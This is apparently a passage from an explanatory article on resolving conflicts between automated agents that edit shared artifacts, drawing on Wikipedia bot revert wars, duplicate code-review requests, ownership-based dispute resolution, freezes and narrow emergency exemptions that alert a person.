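That one turn ends the current loop but doesn't prevent another. For a lasting fix, the engineer makes each agent lock both files before reading them, and records the rule in the editing tool so that the agents don't have to remember it.

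Taking turns works only if each agent can see the result of the previous turn. *How I Debugged My Own Spam* describes an agent whose sessions each checked for an existing request before requesting an automated code review. Two sessions checked within seconds of each other, found no request, and both posted one. GitHub doesn't always show a new comment immediately, so a session that starts just after another has posted can also post a duplicate.

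This problem left eight unwanted comments on one pull request. Four hours earlier, a fix for failed checks had stopped similar spam elsewhere, so the same symptom had two causes. Repeating the test after a fix is therefore worthwhile, even if the first explanation seems convincing.

### When the agents have different owners

If the agents belong to two different people, the owner of the shared artifact should decide what it contains, not whichever of the two responds first. A leader the owners appointed earlier, whether a person or an agent, can decide instead. Each agent's owner then has to change the agent's instructions to match the decision or lose write access.

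Geiger and Halfaker explain that very controversial cases about Wikipedia bots can go to the site's Arbitration Committee. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, administrators should not normally use their powers in disputes they are involved in. Similarly, the owner of one of the disputing agents may freeze the setting in an emergency but should leave the ruling to someone else.

Who needs to be involved also depends on what the disagreement is about. Geiger and Halfaker distinguish conflicts over what bots should do from conflicts over how they should do it. The earlier dispute over the format of copyright justifications is about method, whereas a dispute over whether to remove the images would be about the goal. Developers can often settle disputes over method between themselves, but disputes over the goal need someone with authority over the artifact. The reverts may look the same in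 both cases, so someone has to ask which kind of dispute it is.

An owner may not reply, so the question should include a deadline and a notice that the artifact's owner will decide alone after that. If nobody has authority over the artifact, as in some public spaces, an owner can still end the revert war by stopping their own agent. Wikipedia gives its editors similar advice.

### Urgent repairs during a freeze

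A freeze blocks both agents, even if one is right. When CyberBot II deleted parts of Wikipedia references and AnomieBOT restored them, a freeze on each page would have blocked AnomieBOT's correct repairs. A freeze that kept the latest version might have left the references broken until someone intervened. Restoring the version from before the dispute would have avoided leaving them broken.

Freezing the pages would still have limited the waste. With a limit of three returns on each of the 15 affected pages, the war would have ended after at most 45 reverts instead of 396. But CyberBot II could then have moved on to other pages. If the same agent causes alarms on several artifacts, pausing that agent is better than freezing each artifact in turn.

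Wikipedia allows for urgent repairs by exempting eight kinds of revert from its policy, including the removal of obvious vandalism, clear copyright violations and poorly sourced contentious claims about living people. The exemptions are narrow. The one for vandalism, for example, covers only edits that any well-intentioned user would recognise as vandalism. Under the policy, editors who claim an exemption must explain it where others can see it, and should not revert if they are in doubt.

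Developers can give agents a similar short list of exempt emergency edits, such as removing a leaked password or undoing a settings change that made a service stop responding. Software should check that the emergency is real wherever possible, because an agent's explanation may be wrong, as CyberBot II's edit summaries were. The software should allow one exempt write and alert a person immediately. If another agent undoes that write, the software can restore it once and then block both agents until the person responds.

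An artifact needs more exemptions from a freeze when people take longer to respond. If an engineer is always on duty, a strict freeze delays a correct repair by only a few minutes. On a service that nobody checks over the weekend, the same freeze could leave a failure unrepaired from Friday evening until Monday morning.
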